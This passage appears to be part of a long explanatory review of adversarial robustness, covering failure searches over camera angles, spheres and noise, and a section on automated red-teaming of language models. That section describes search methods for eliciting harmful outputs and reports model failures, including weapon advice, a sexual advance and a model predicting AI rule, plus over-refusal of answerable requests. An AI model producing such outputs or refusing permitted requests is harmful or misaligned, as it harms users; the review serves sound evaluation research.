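| ResNet18 | 75% | 71% | 1.83% | 42% | 6.52% |
| ResNet18, pretrained | 76% | 58% | 1.79% | 36% | 5.36% |
| Anti-aliased network | 82% | 45% | 2.32% | 40% | 7.03% |
| Truly shift-invariant network | 80% | 53% | 2.22% | 25% | 6.72% |
| ViT | 58% | 85% | 1.34% | 65% | 4.63% |
| DeiT | 63% | 85% | 1.27% | 51% | 4.54% |
| DeiT, distilled | 64% | 86% | 1.22% | 55% | 4.49% |

A slight camera movement caused ResNet18, a standard image classifier, to fail in 71% of cases. Even the two networks designed to cope with shifted images failed about half the time. Each attack rate comes from 20 starting images with ten repeats, or about 200 images, which gives a margin of error of six or seven percentage points. The gap between ResNet18 and the three transformers at the bottom of the table is larger than that, but the gap between the two shift-resistant networks may be due to chance.

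These results support the third premise but provide little evidence about the second, because random testing had already found the problem. ResNet18 mislabelled a quarter of random images, and Madan and colleagues found no clear pattern in the camera and light settings that caused the errors. When failures are that common and widespread, many correctly labelled images will have one nearby. If neighbouring images failed independently a quarter of the time, ten random tries would find a failure in 94% of cases without an evolutionary search. Real failures cluster, so the true figure would be lower. A useful comparison would be the failure rate among random camera settings at the same small distance from the starting settings.

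The attack rate also leaves out images that the model gets wrong from the start. Counting them as failures gives the adversarial risk under small camera movements. For ResNet18 this is 25% plus 71% of the remaining 75%, or 78%. It is 55% for the anti-aliased network and 91% for ViT.

Madan and colleagues also took photographs from ImageNet, a large standard collection, and used a model to generate new views of them. They found small changes of perspective that caused errors in a ResNet18 and in CLIP, a model from OpenAI. They acknowledge that they could not be sure the generated views were in-distribution.

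### Failures near every input of an accurate model

A second experiment by the same team is a better test of whether random testing misses failures. The inputs were lists of 20, 100 or 500 numbers, all between −10 and 10 in one class and all between 20 and 40 in the other. This task is very easy, since checking whether the first number is above 15 always gives the right class.

Small neural networks classified more than 99% of random test points correctly. But until the training sets became very large, the attack rate was close to 100%, meaning that from nearly every correctly classified point, the search found a point in the same class that the network misclassified.

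More training data eventually helped, but the amount needed rose steeply with the size of the input. Inputs of 100 numbers needed almost 100 times as much data as inputs of 20, and for inputs of 500 numbers even ten million training points were not enough. Adding 20,000 of the failures to a training set of 100,000 points left the attack rate at 100%, because the failures were themselves ordinary points and adding them only made the training set slightly larger.

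Some networks trained on large datasets were robust and others weren't. To find out why, Madan and colleagues took one robust network, trained on 100,000 lists of 20 numbers, and varied one source of randomness at a time.

| What changed | Mean attack rate |
|---|---|
| Random choices in the search | 14% |
| Random choices during training | 22% |
| Sample of training data | 8% |
| Network's initial random weights | 99% |

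New initial weights turned a fairly robust network into one with a failure near almost every input. A tester who looked only at accuracy would have seen little difference, since the researchers attacked only networks that scored above 99%. (They had picked the first network because it was robust, so the result may simply mean that most initial weights lead to fragile networks and that this one was lucky.)

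In slices through the input space, the failures formed a continuous region near the edge of the class rather than isolated spikes. Madan and colleagues take this as support for the theory that in high dimensions most inputs lie close to a true boundary between classes, so a model that places the boundary slightly wrong will have failures near most inputs. They extend the explanation to the rendered images, but the evidence there is weaker because they couldn't plot the boundary between, say, chairs and tables, and the camera search involved only ten dimensions. The 25% error rate may be enough to explain the failures in those images.

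### Why failures can be both rare and close

A flat boundary shows how a model can rarely fail at random and still have a failure close to every input. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, worked out this case for images with Gaussian noise. Suppose the noise adds a random amount of typical size $s$ to each of the image's $n$ numbers, and the region where the model fails begins at a flat boundary a distance $d$ away. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary matters. That part is a normal random variable with standard deviation $s$, so the probability of a failure is

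$$\mu = \Phi(-d/s), \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad d = -s\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. If noise causes a failure 0.1% of the time, the nearest failure is $3.1s$ away.

The noise as a whole is far longer than that. Its squared length is the sum of $n$ squared terms that average $s^2$ each, so its typical length is $s\sqrt{n}$. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, $n$ is 150,528 and the typical length is $388s$. Almost all of this length lies in directions that don't bring the image closer to the boundary, so an attacker who knows the right direction can cause a failure with a change about 125 times shorter.

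In three dimensions, the comparison is reversed. With a 1% failure rate, the nearest failure is $2.3s$ away, while typical noise has length $1.7s$. Our intuitions come from spaces like this, where rare failures are far away.

Making failures rarer doesn't push the boundary back much:

| Failure rate under noise | Distance to the nearest failure | Typical noise length divided by that distance, for 150,528 numbers |
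|---|---|---|
| 10% | $1.28s$ | 303 |
| 1% | $2.33s$ | 167 |
| 0.1% | $3.09s$ | 126 |
| 1 in a million | $4.75s$ | 82 |
| 1 in a billion | $6.00s$ | 65 |

Cutting a model's failure rate under noise from 1% to one in a billion would make it ten million times more reliable, but an attacker would need a change only 2.6 times larger to make it fail.

The boundaries of real neural networks aren't flat. To see how much this matters, Ford and colleagues measured the noise level at which various image classifiers failed 1% of the time, then used projected gradient descent to look for the nearest failure. Most distances were close to the formula's predictions. The largest deviation came from an adversarially trained model, whose failures were further away than predicted.

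In one example, noise with $s=0.08$ made a classifier label a picture of a panda as a miniature poodle 0.1% of the time. The formula predicts a poodle error at a distance of 0.246 from the original picture, and an attack found one at 0.189. A typical noisy copy was about 31 away. An attack free to target any wrong label found an error at 0.024, so a calculation based on one wrong label can greatly overstate the distance to the nearest error of any kind.

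For noisy images, a flat boundary is the best case. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, a theorem from the 1970s, implies that if any model fails on a share $\mu$ of noisy copies (with $\mu$ below one half), then at least half of all noisy copies lie within $-s\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$ of a failure, whatever the shape of the failure region. Five classifiers that Ford and colleagues tested were already close to this limit, so the only way to move failures much further from noisy images was to make fewer errors on them. The theorem limits only the distance from noisy copies to failures, not the distance from the clean picture.

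### Spheres and hypercubes

Noisy photographs may not be part of ordinary use, but with some artificial datasets researchers can keep both the starting point of a search and the failure it finds inside the data distribution. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, drew random points from two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3. The model had to decide which sphere each point came from.

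They trained a network on 50 million points, then tested it on 20 million more and saw no errors. They then ran projected gradient descent, modified to move the point back onto its sphere after every step. Every point this attack visits keeps its correct label and is as likely as any other point in its class. Starting from random points on the inner sphere, the attack reached an error after a mean distance of 0.18, whereas the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

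The same isoperimetric reasoning explains this. If a model misclassifies a fraction $\mu$ of the inner sphere in $n$ dimensions, the average distance to the nearest error is at most about $\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)/\sqrt{n}$, however the errors are arranged. In 500 dimensions, this limit is about 0.10 for an error rate of 1% and 0.23 for one in ten million. The average distance is largest when all the errors form a cap around one pole, but in high dimensions nearly all of a sphere's area lies close to the equator, so even a cap with a small share of the area extends almost to the equator.

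Gilmer and colleagues used a simpler network to estimate error rates too small to measure. Its decision boundary is an ellipsoid with 500 coefficients, and the model is perfect only if all of them lie within a certain range. After training on a million points, 325 of the coefficients were outside that range. For a typical point the deviations cancelled out, and the estimated error rate was about $10^{-20}$. At ten million random inputs a day, one failure would be expected about every 27 billion years. An in-distribution search can therefore find failures that, for practical purposes, will never happen by chance, so the first premise needs a probability attached.

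The researchers also started the simpler network with all its coefficients correct, which made it a perfect classifier, and then trained it further. Because training optimised average loss, the average loss on test data fell while the worst-case loss rose quickly. After 1,000 steps, the attack could find errors again.

In *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody proved a similar result for equally likely strings of $n$ bits. If a classifier is wrong on 1% of strings, then for large $n$ an attacker can raise the error rate to 50% by changing at most about $1.17\sqrt{n}$ bits in each string, and to 99% by changing at most about $2.34\sqrt{n}$. For strings of 10,000 bits, these limits are 117 and 234 changes, while two random strings differ in about 5,000 places.

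The number 1.17 comes from the arrangement of errors that is hardest to reach, in which the classifier fails on the 1% of strings with the most ones. The number of ones has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{n}/2$, so this group begins 2.33 standard deviations, or about $1.17\sqrt{n}$ ones, above the mean. Reaching it from a typical string requires flipping about that many zeros.

Diochnos and colleagues also note that researchers define a successful attack differently. Some compare the model's answer on the changed input with its answer on the original, some with the right answer for the original, and others with the right answer for the changed input. The definitions agree if a small change never alters the right answer. That isn't guaranteed in a search across the ordinary distribution, so such a search needs the third definition and a way to label whatever it finds. Labels are automatic for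 rendered scenes and spheres, but a judge has to label photographs and prompts.

Both theorems assume an evenly spread distribution and a model that still makes some errors. A model that measured a point's distance from the centre would classify the spheres perfectly, so an attacker would find no errors. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes a way to learn such a model from a modest number of examples, and the resulting classifier is almost perfect on this dataset even under attack.

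### How far real images share this geometry

Real images aren't spread evenly over a sphere. Gilmer and colleagues tested how much this matters on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. They built an artificial set of errors that covered 1% of images but lay at a mean distance of 6.59 from the other images. An ordinary network with an error rate of 0.7% had errors at a mean distance of only 1.3. Its errors were therefore much closer than the geometry of the data required.

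Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues developed a general way to make this comparison in *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (2019). They look for a region that contains a given share of the images and grows as little as possible when they add every image within a distance $\epsilon$ of it. If a classifier misclassified all the images in that region and no others, the enlarged region would contain every image that an attacker could push into an error, and its share of the images would be the classifier's adversarial risk. For changes of up to 8 steps out of 255 per pixel on CIFAR-10, they found a region with 14% of the images that grew to 29%. A leading adversarially trained classifier of the time had an error rate of 13% and an adversarial risk of 53%.

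The attack thus added 40 percentage points to the real classifier's error rate, while the geometry accounted for at most about 15. On MNIST the geometry explained more, since the best region found had an adversarial risk of 8.3%, compared with 10.7% for the real classifier. *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* (2021) introduced a more accurate search for regions. According to *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021), this strengthened the conclusion that geometry explains only a small part of image classifiers' vulnerability. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) likewise presents the sphere result as a warning about high-dimensional geometry, but one that probably doesn't explain real adversarial examples by itself.

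If the geometry made nearby failures unavoidable, the only remedy for a bad result would be to reduce the ordinary error rate. But on real images, it seems possible to make failures harder to reach without making them rarer.

### What an attack rate leaves out

The share of inputs with a failure nearby can be far higher than the share that fail. In the flat-boundary example, if every picture has a failure $3.1s$ away, the attack rate at that distance is 100%, but noise makes the model fail only 0.1% of the time. On the spheres, the attack rate was also about 100%, but the error rates were too small to observe, some as low as $10^{-20}$.

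The size of the failure region matters, but an attack rate gives almost no information about it. Suppose a small neighbourhood around one camera configuration contains a failure region a tenth as wide in every direction. The region takes up a thousandth of the neighbourhood if only the camera's three position coordinates vary, but one part in ten billion if all ten camera settings vary. The attack rate could be the same in both cases.

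A tester can learn which failures are likely by sampling them instead of searching for the nearest one. In *Sampling Prediction-Matching Examples in Neural Networks*, Booth, Shah and colleagues (2020) start with a program that generates images from a few random numbers. They choose a target prediction, such as complete uncertainty between two labels, and use Markov chain Monte Carlo to draw images that produce it, in proportion to how often the program would generate them. In one test, a classifier distinguished simple drawings of houses from drawings of rockets. The method found far more ambiguous drawings than ordinary sampling did, and many had proportions between those of a typical house and a typical rocket. For real data, testers must first train the generating program, and the samples are only as realistic as the images it generates. With one such program for handwritten digits, the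 method returned fewer than ten distinct images.

A failure that is rare overall can still happen often to a particular user, because people don't draw a fresh input from the distribution each time. If one camera angle in a million makes a classifier fail, the average customer is at little risk, but a shop that mounts its camera at that angle will have a system that fails all day. The same is true of a person whose job involves asking a chatbot the same unusual kind of question. Searching the ordinary distribution for failures can reveal such cases, which the average failure rate doesn't show.

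### Ordinary prompts

Prompts are harder to handle than rendered images because no list of numerical ranges defines what users might type. Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, trained language models to write prompts that elicit a chosen behaviour, and reached a 100% attack success rate on part of a standard set of harmful requests. But users may never type anything like the prompts found this way.

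One response is to favour likely text. *ASTPrompter* (2024) builds on adaptive stress testing, which looks for the likely ways a system can fail. It rewards the attacking model for prompts that are both effective and probable. *How Toxic Can You Get?* (2025) describes an evolutionary search for prompts that lead to toxic answers, and checks how natural the prompts are using a language model's probabilities and human raters. However, fluency is a weak test of whether a prompt is ordinary, because users of a given product will never send most fluent sentences.

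*Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character* (Rahn, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes a search for categories of prompts instead of single prompts. A category is a short description, such as "The query is in Chinese. The query asks about family roles." The search uses three models. The first proposes categories, and the second writes realistic user queries that fit a category. The third, the judge, scores how badly the target model's answers break a stated principle, for example that the assistant should not be sexist. The researchers can also filter out queries that directly ask for the bad behaviour.

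They tried two search algorithms. One uses reinforcement learning to train the model that proposes categories, rewarding it when the queries in a category lead to bad answers. The model that writes the queries stays fixed, so training doesn't push it towards strange wording. The other algorithm keeps a pool of the worst exchanges found so far and uses a language model to identify what their queries have in common, which becomes the next category. It then drops some of the category's attributes, tries new queries and adds the worst results to the pool.

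Both algorithms outperformed the baselines across seven target models and 12 principles. The failures included responses to requests that don't require ill intent. When users asked for a list of prison survival items, GPT-4.1-Mini recommended illegal weapons. When asked in Chinese for a timeline of the distant future, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct predicted that AI would rule humanity.

A rare category with a high failure rate may cause no more failures overall than a common category with a low one. Suppose one query in 100,000 belongs to a category that fails 30% of the time, and one in 100 belongs to another that fails 0.03% of the time. Each category produces three failures per million queries. Rahn and colleagues recognise that both kinds matter, but a search that maximises the average badness within a category tends to find the first and miss the second. The search also doesn't measure how common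 a category is, which requires data from real traffic.

In *WeirdChat*, Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues (2026) searched six recent open-weight models (which anyone can download) for odd or harmful responses to single prompts, then grouped similar prompts. They collected more than 1,300 patterns of such behaviour. One model made a sexual advance to a user who had asked how to clean grout. Another replied in Russian to an English question about an overcrowded lifeboat.

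They also sampled many new answers to estimate how often each behaviour occurs. This step is essential because the search favours prompts that happened to fail when they were tried. If a search tries 1,000 prompts that each have a 1% elicitation probability (the chance that one sampled answer shows the behaviour), about ten will fail on the first attempt, and each of those will appear to fail 100% of the time. In WeirdChat, the resampled rates ranged from 1% to nearly 100%.

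A strong search finds inputs that the judge wrongly marks as failures, as well as inputs on which the model really fails. An early version of the judge for self-harm counted advice to put ice on the skin as harmful. Chowdhury and colleagues therefore had people review the exchanges the search found, and revised the judge's instructions until its verdicts consistently matched theirs. Without such checks, most of the failures attributed to a model may be errors by the judge.

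### Whether the failures reveal anything general

The fourth premise, that the failures are evidence about how a model generalises, is the hardest to establish. At a minimum, a failure should survive small changes of wording. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) studies cases where language models apply a trained behaviour in the wrong context, such as refusing a request they should answer, and attributes them to patterns in the training data. The researchers made 20 altered versions of each failing prompt. The average failure rate was generally in the tens of percent, and the alterations reduced it only marginally. A user could therefore encounter these failures without typing one exact prompt.

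Stronger evidence comes from failures that different models share. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026) tested 34 models on a fixed set of clinical questions. More than half of the models made a high-risk error on each of the 15 worst questions, and 33 of the 34 did on the very worst. Many models chose the same harmful answer. An accident in one network's initial weights can't explain that, so the models must share a cause, either in the questions or in their training material. Supplying accurate evidence with the questions lowered the mean rate of high-risk errors from 12.0% to 2.6%, which suggests that missing knowledge caused many of them. Ranking ordinary test questions by how many models failed was enough to find these failures, without an elaborate search.

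Other results are less encouraging. *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics* (2026) took 241 multiple-choice questions that a Qwen model had answered correctly and searched for natural rewordings that would make it fail. A score fixed in advance and based on the model's internal activity guided the search, and nobody looked at the model's answers until the search was over. Among 25,691 candidates, the score helped pick out individual rewordings that caused failures, but these didn't form any new, reusable type of wording that does so. Chowdhury and colleagues also can't yet explain most of the failures they found, such as why the lifeboat question leads to an answer in Russian.

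A failure found by search supports a claim about generalisation only after further tests. If the failure persists when the input is reworded and appears in other models, it probably reflects something the models have learned or failed to learn. If it depends on the exact input and on one set of initial weights, as some failures in simple data may, fixing it will probably do little to improve performance on the rest of the distribution.

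### Reading three numbers together

A tester who runs both kinds of search can compare three numbers. The first is average accuracy on random inputs. The second, the in-distribution worst case, is the share of random inputs that the model gets right and for which the search finds no nearby ordinary input that the model gets wrong. The third, the unrestricted worst case, is the same share when the search may also leave the ordinary distribution, for example by adjusting individual pixels. For ResNet18 on the rendered images with a moving camera, average accuracy is 75% and the in-distribution worst case is about 22%.

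If both searches were perfect and covered the same distance, the numbers could only fall or stay the same from the first to the third, because each step gives the search more inputs to choose from. These invented results show what we can learn from the size of each drop.

| Average | In-distribution worst case | Unrestricted worst case | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 97% | 5% | The third number underestimates robustness in ordinary use. |
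| 99% | 5% | 3% | The average may overestimate robustness in ordinary use. |
| 75% | 22% | 10% | The average had already revealed a serious problem. |
| 99% | 40% | 70% | The unrestricted attack was too weak, so the third number overestimates robustness. |

In the first row, nearly all the failures occur on inputs outside the ordinary distribution. They matter if someone can and will construct such inputs, but they are a poor guide to how the model behaves when nobody does.

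The second row is the hardest to interpret, because the network trained on spheres would produce the same pattern. Whether the average was misleading depends on how probable the failures are, so the next step is to sample inputs around them and measure how often the model fails. It also depends on whether the distribution of inputs will stay the same. A failure region with a probability of one in a million is harmless in a small, stable application, but could become a serious problem if a new group of users or a new camera position moved much of the traffic into it.

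The result in the fourth row would be impossible if both searches were perfect, because an unrestricted attacker can also use any ordinary input that makes the model fail. It happens when the unrestricted attack uses a method that fails on this model, such as following uninformative gradients, and the in-distribution search uses a better one. The tester should then discard the 70% figure and run a stronger attack.

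These comparisons require the unrestricted search to include the ordinary changes, and in many published tests it doesn't. Moving a camera by 2% can change thousands of pixels by far more than 8 steps out of 255, so an attack with that pixel limit would exclude the new view. A model could then do better under the pixel attack than under the camera search without a fault in either, because the two measure robustness to different changes.

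## When an attack overstates the danger from chance disturbances

Rossolini (2026), in *How Worst-Case Are Adversarial Attacks?*, found that results from most attacks greatly overstate the danger from random noise of the same size. Safety researchers often use attack results as a cautious estimate of how a model copes with disturbances that nobody intends, but a classifier that fails when an attack changes every pixel slightly may not fail under random noise of that size.

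### Random noise of the same size

The most direct check is to replace the attack with random noise under the same limit. Rossolini took images that ResNet-50 classified correctly and added random noise of a fixed size to each, up to 700,000 times. An image counted as a failure if any try produced a wrong label. With 700,000 tries, there is about an even chance of exposing an image that fails once in a million draws.

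This rule heavily favours the noise, but on both ImageNet and CIFAR-10 the noise still caused errors on far fewer images than attacks of the same size did. The two rates were close only when the limit on pixel changes was large. High-dimensional geometry explains much of the gap, since almost none of random noise's length lies in any one direction.

The gap also appears outside image classification. *Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Neural Operator Digital Twins* (2026) studies neural networks used in place of slow simulations of heat and fluid flow in nuclear systems. An optimised search that could alter three of one network's inputs succeeded in 94.5% of cases, compared with 1.0% for random changes to three inputs within the same bounds.

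### Noise that leans towards the attack

Uniform noise and an attack are two extremes, and Rossolini defines a measure that runs from one to the other. Directional perturbation risk is the probability that a model fails under noise that leans towards a given attack. A tester estimates it as follows:

1. Run an attack on an image and record the direction $v$ of the change it makes.
2. Draw a random number for every pixel value from a standard normal distribution, and add $\kappa$ times $v$ to the result.
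3. Rescale this noise to the same size as the attack's change.
4. Add it to the original image and run the classifier.
5. Repeat many times (Rossolini used 256 draws per image) and record the share of failures.

In symbols, for an image $x$ with correct label $y$ and a change of size $r$,

$$\mathcal{R}(x; v, \kappa, r) = \Pr_{\xi\sim\mathcal{N}(\kappa v,\, I)}\big[f(x+\Pi_r(\xi))\neq y\big]$$

where $\Pi_r$ is the rescaling in step 3. At $\kappa=0$, the noise has no preferred direction. As $\kappa$ grows, it lines up with the attack, and in the limit the risk becomes the ordinary attack success rate. If failures are already common at low $\kappa$, the attack has found a broad region that noise might plausibly reach. If they appear only at high $\kappa$, they depend on a precise combination of pixel changes.

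Whether $\kappa$ counts as low depends on the number of values in the image, $D$. The random part of the noise is about $\sqrt{D}$ long, which is 388 for ImageNet, so $\kappa$ must be well below 388 for the random part to dominate. Rossolini proposes a reference value of $\kappa^*=D^{1/4}$, about 19 for ImageNet and 7 for CIFAR-10. The cosine of the angle between the noise and the attack averages roughly $\kappa/\sqrt{D+\kappa^2}$. At $\kappa^*$, the angle for ImageNet is about 87 degrees, compared with 90 degrees for noise with no preferred direction.

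### Stronger attacks, lower risk

Rossolini ran six attacks on 2,000 ImageNet images. The table gives the results for ResNet-50 when no pixel value may change by more than 4 steps out of 255. The last column converts $\kappa$ into the angle between the noise and the attack.

| Attack | Success rate | Risk at $\kappa^*$ | $\kappa$ at which risk reaches 25% | Angle at that $\kappa$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
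| PGD, 20 steps | 100% | 1.5% | 244 | 58° |
| PGD, 5 steps | 99.9% | 2.6% | 153 | 69° |
| PGN | 100% | 6.1% | 67 | 80° |
| MI-FGSM | 99.9% | 7.9% | 54 | 82° |
| FGSM | 92.9% | 9.4% | 52 | 82° |
| Directional noisy attack | 99.0% | 10.6% | 41 | 84° |

With 20 steps, PGD (projected gradient descent) made the model fail on every image, but noise biased towards the perturbations it found caused a failure only 1.5% of the time. FGSM (the fast gradient sign method) is much cruder. It computes the gradient once and moves every pixel value by the full amount allowed in the direction that raises the loss. It made the model fail on 93% of images, but noise biased towards its perturbations caused failures six times as often as it did for PGD.

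Rossolini's explanation is that PGD settles in very narrow failure regions. Geometry probably contributes too. At $\kappa^*$, only about 5% of the noise's length points along the attack, so the risk depends on how much harm a small step in that direction does. FGSM follows the gradient at the original image, which shows where small steps do the most harm. PGD recomputes the gradient as it goes and ends with a perturbation that is very harmful at full length, but a small step in the same direction may do fairly little harm.

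A high success rate doesn't by itself mean a low risk. MI-FGSM, which takes ten steps with momentum, succeeded on 99.9% of images and still had a risk of 7.9%. The directional noisy attack, which Rossolini designed to find broad failure regions, averages the gradient over ten noisy copies of the image at each step. It succeeded almost as often as PGD and had the highest risk of the six attacks, but its success rate was still more than nine times its risk at $\kappa^*$. When Rossolini instead limited the Euclidean length of the change to 2.0, PGD had a slightly higher risk with 20 steps (6.9%) than with 5 (5.4%), so extra steps don't always make an attack less informative about noise.

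Other work also suggests that many attacks depend on fragile patterns. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) examined images produced by 100 steps of PGD. For one group of them, ordinary random flips, crops, small rotations and colour changes restored the right answer about 86% of the time. The model had been trained with such alterations, and the attack did not account for them. Other attack images rely more on real features of the data, and the paper treats the two kinds as ends of a spectrum.

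### Confidence as a warning sign

Rossolini also found that at $\kappa=5$, the images that failed under nearly all the noise were mostly ones on which the model already had low confidence, meaning that it assigned a low probability to its chosen label. Confident predictions had a risk close to zero, even on images that an ordinary attack might defeat. Many confident predictions became vulnerable only at $\kappa$ of 50 or more. For ViT-B, a transformer, no tested image with a confidence above 0.8 reached a risk of 50%, even at $\kappa=20$.

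A model's confidence seems to be useful under mild noise, although earlier research found it unreliable against attackers, who can push a model into confident mistakes. An operator who expects only chance disturbances could send low-confidence cases to a person and catch many of the likely failures, but this would be a poor defence against an attacker.

Physical tests provide some support for this. In *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied 44 classifiers on pictures that were labelled correctly at first and then rephotographed from a screen or a print. The 20% of pictures with the lowest original confidence included 58% of the failures under mild screen conditions and 36% under mild print conditions. A random 20% of pictures would include about 20% of the failures.

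### The limits of the noise comparison

Rossolini states that $\kappa^*$ is a convenient reference point, not an optimal or universal one, and that the conclusions rest on the general pattern at low $\kappa$. This caution is warranted because noise at $\kappa^*$ is close to uniform in most respects but is skewed towards the attack direction by about 19 standard deviations, which would practically never happen with uniform noise.

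Suppose the model fails once an image has moved towards a flat boundary by 2% of the noise's length. Noise at $\kappa^*$ moves the image about 5% of the noise's length in that direction, so it nearly always causes a failure. Uniform noise would cause a failure about 4 times in $10^{15}$. The 1.5% risk for PGD may therefore still be much higher than the risk from uniform noise.

Rossolini supports the choice of $\kappa^*$ by showing that directional perturbation risk at $\kappa^*$ ranks images in roughly the same order as uniform noise does, and that this agreement starts to fall quickly near that value. Similar rankings do not show how high the risk is, so directional perturbation risk at $\kappa^*$ is useful for comparing attacks or images but does not estimate how often a camera's output will be misclassified.

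However, noise of the same size as an attack is an easy test for a model to pass, because it is very mild. A Euclidean length of 2.0 spread over 150,528 values changes a typical value by only 1.3 brightness steps out of 255. Under a limit of 4 steps per value, the noise is milder still. It is scaled across the whole image so that the largest draw stays within the limit, which moves a typical value by less than one step, while PGD can move every value by 4.

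An attack can be more informative about much stronger noise than about noise of its own size. In the flat-boundary calculation that Ford and colleagues used, an attack that succeeds at a Euclidean distance of 0.25 implies a 1% failure rate under noise with a standard deviation of about 27 brightness steps. This noise is much larger than the attack, so the result does not conflict with Rossolini's. Ford and colleagues also found that models trained on noise still made many errors around most CIFAR-10 test images, so the overall error rate was not due to a few difficult images.

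Neither calculation covers the disturbances that usually affect cameras, such as fog, motion blur and a dirty lens. These change neighbouring pixels together, often by large amounts, whereas Rossolini's noise changes each pixel independently apart from the slight lean. A model might withstand all the independent noise it receives and still fail in fog.

### What real attackers would do

Attack scores could still be good measures of security even if they exaggerate the danger from chance disturbances. Gilmer and colleagues argue that scores from small-perturbation attacks usually aren't good measures of security, because real attackers have different options. They group attackers by which inputs each attacker is free to submit.

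| What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|
| A given input, with changes that no person could detect | No compelling case found |
| A given input, with any changes that preserve its content | A pirated broadcast |
| Anything that would not look suspicious to a person | A disguise that must fool both a face-recognition camera and the guards nearby |
| Anything that delivers the required content or function | Spam or malware |
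| Anything at all | A fake face used to unlock a stolen phone |

Most papers on defences assume something close to the first row. They often justify this with the example of an attacker who puts a barely visible pattern on a stop sign so that self-driving cars ignore it. Gilmer and colleagues point out that this attacker could knock the sign over or put a bag over it, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light and from any angle. Signs also blow down in the wind, so a safe car has to cope with a missing sign whether or not there is an attacker.

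They raise similar objections to other examples. Malware authors can rewrite a whole program as long as it still works, so they have no reason to make only a few changes to an existing file. Someone who wants to avoid traffic cameras can spray a number plate with a clear coating meant to overexpose the photograph. This also works when a person reviews the picture, unlike a pattern that fools only the software.

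A score based on small changes can therefore be too pessimistic if it counts failures that no attacker would bother to cause, but it can also be too optimistic. Gilmer and colleagues tested the leading defence for handwritten digits, which nobody had broken for changes of up to 0.3 per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1. They changed the background without limit but left the digit and the pixels next to it alone. People could still read every digit, but the model's accuracy fell to zero. They also drew a line across the image at a random angle, which requires no knowledge of the model. Half the time, this caused an error within six attempts.

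An even simpler attacker makes no changes and keeps submitting ordinary inputs until one fails. Gilmer and colleagues call this the test set attack. Many defences make this attack easier because they raise the error rate on unchanged inputs. In the PRBench comparison on CIFAR-10, adversarial training raised that rate from about 5% to 16%. The model would therefore fail about three times as often against this attacker, even though it does far better against pixel attacks.

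Later reviews of incidents mostly support the complaint about realism. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) examined published cases of supposedly real-world attacks, most of them from a list kept by the research organisation MITRE. In some, the attack would not have achieved what a real attacker wanted. In others, academics had attacked a working product without malice, and it was unclear who else would want to attack it.

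The same doubts apply to systems that look for intruders in network traffic. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) notes that outsiders can't normally see such a model's gradients or send it queries. It cites earlier work by Apruzzese and colleagues, who knew of no concrete evidence that a real attacker had ever used gradients to evade intrusion detection. A successful evasion might leave no evidence, so this is weaker support than it sounds. Still, simple changes made without any knowledge of the model seem to be the more practical threat.

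### Where someone chooses the input

None of this helps a defender whose attackers have the freedom that the test assumes. If they can run PGD against ResNet-50 and submit the result, the relevant figure is 100%, not 1.5%.

Advert blockers provide at least one such case. Some use an image classifier to recognise adverts on the screen. *AdVersarial* (2018) argues, in reply to Gilmer and colleagues, that attacks on these blockers fit the small-perturbation threat model perfectly. The publisher wants visitors to see a normal advert while the blocker misses it, and can study the blocker in advance. The researchers also built a single pattern that could hide adverts across many websites with a success rate near 100%.

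Ian Goodfellow, one of Gilmer's co-authors, also disagreed with the others' view that a classifier with errors in a larger part of the input space should be easier to attack. He argued that the size of this part usually doesn't matter for security, and used FGSM as his example. FGSM produces one altered image for each original, so its outputs together take up zero volume, and random noise would never hit them. But most undefended models fail on them with very high probability, and an attacker knows exactly how to find them. An attacker cares less about how common an error is than about whether it is easy to find, repeatable and effective on other models.

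Another argument for testing with attacks applies even when no attacker is expected. An attack might reveal a fault, such as reliance on the wrong features, that natural changes also trigger. A successful attack would then be a useful warning even if the exact altered image never occurred.

Results from controlled experiments are mostly discouraging for this idea. Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, built an artificial visual task in which they knew the true boundary between classes. When they restricted attacks to images that the task could produce, the number of adversarial errors fell by 90%. The remaining errors lay mostly near the true boundary and resembled ordinary mistakes on hard images. Most of what the unrestricted attack had found was therefore peculiar to unrealistic images, at least in this task. (The searches over camera angles and spheres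 in the previous section found many failures on realistic inputs, so the share clearly varies.)

*Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) compared vision transformers with internal layers of different widths. As the layer narrowed, accuracy on blurred, noisy or weather-affected CIFAR-10 images fell from 77.2% to 50.2%, along with accuracy on unaltered images. Accuracy under attack was low at every width, so testing only with attacks would not have revealed this drop.

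### From synthetic tests to natural shifts

The broader question is whether models that do well on artificially altered images also do well when real conditions change. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions. They first had to separate robustness from general quality, because a model with higher accuracy on standard images normally has higher accuracy on unfamiliar ones too. Their measure, effective robustness, is

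$$\rho(f)=\text{acc}_2(f)-\beta(\text{acc}_1(f))$$

where $\text{acc}_1$ is accuracy on the standard test set, $\text{acc}_2$ is accuracy on the new one, and $\beta$ is the accuracy on the new set that ordinary models with the same standard accuracy typically reach. If models with 80% accuracy on standard images usually get 70% on new ones, a model that gets 80% and 73% has an effective robustness of 3 percentage points.

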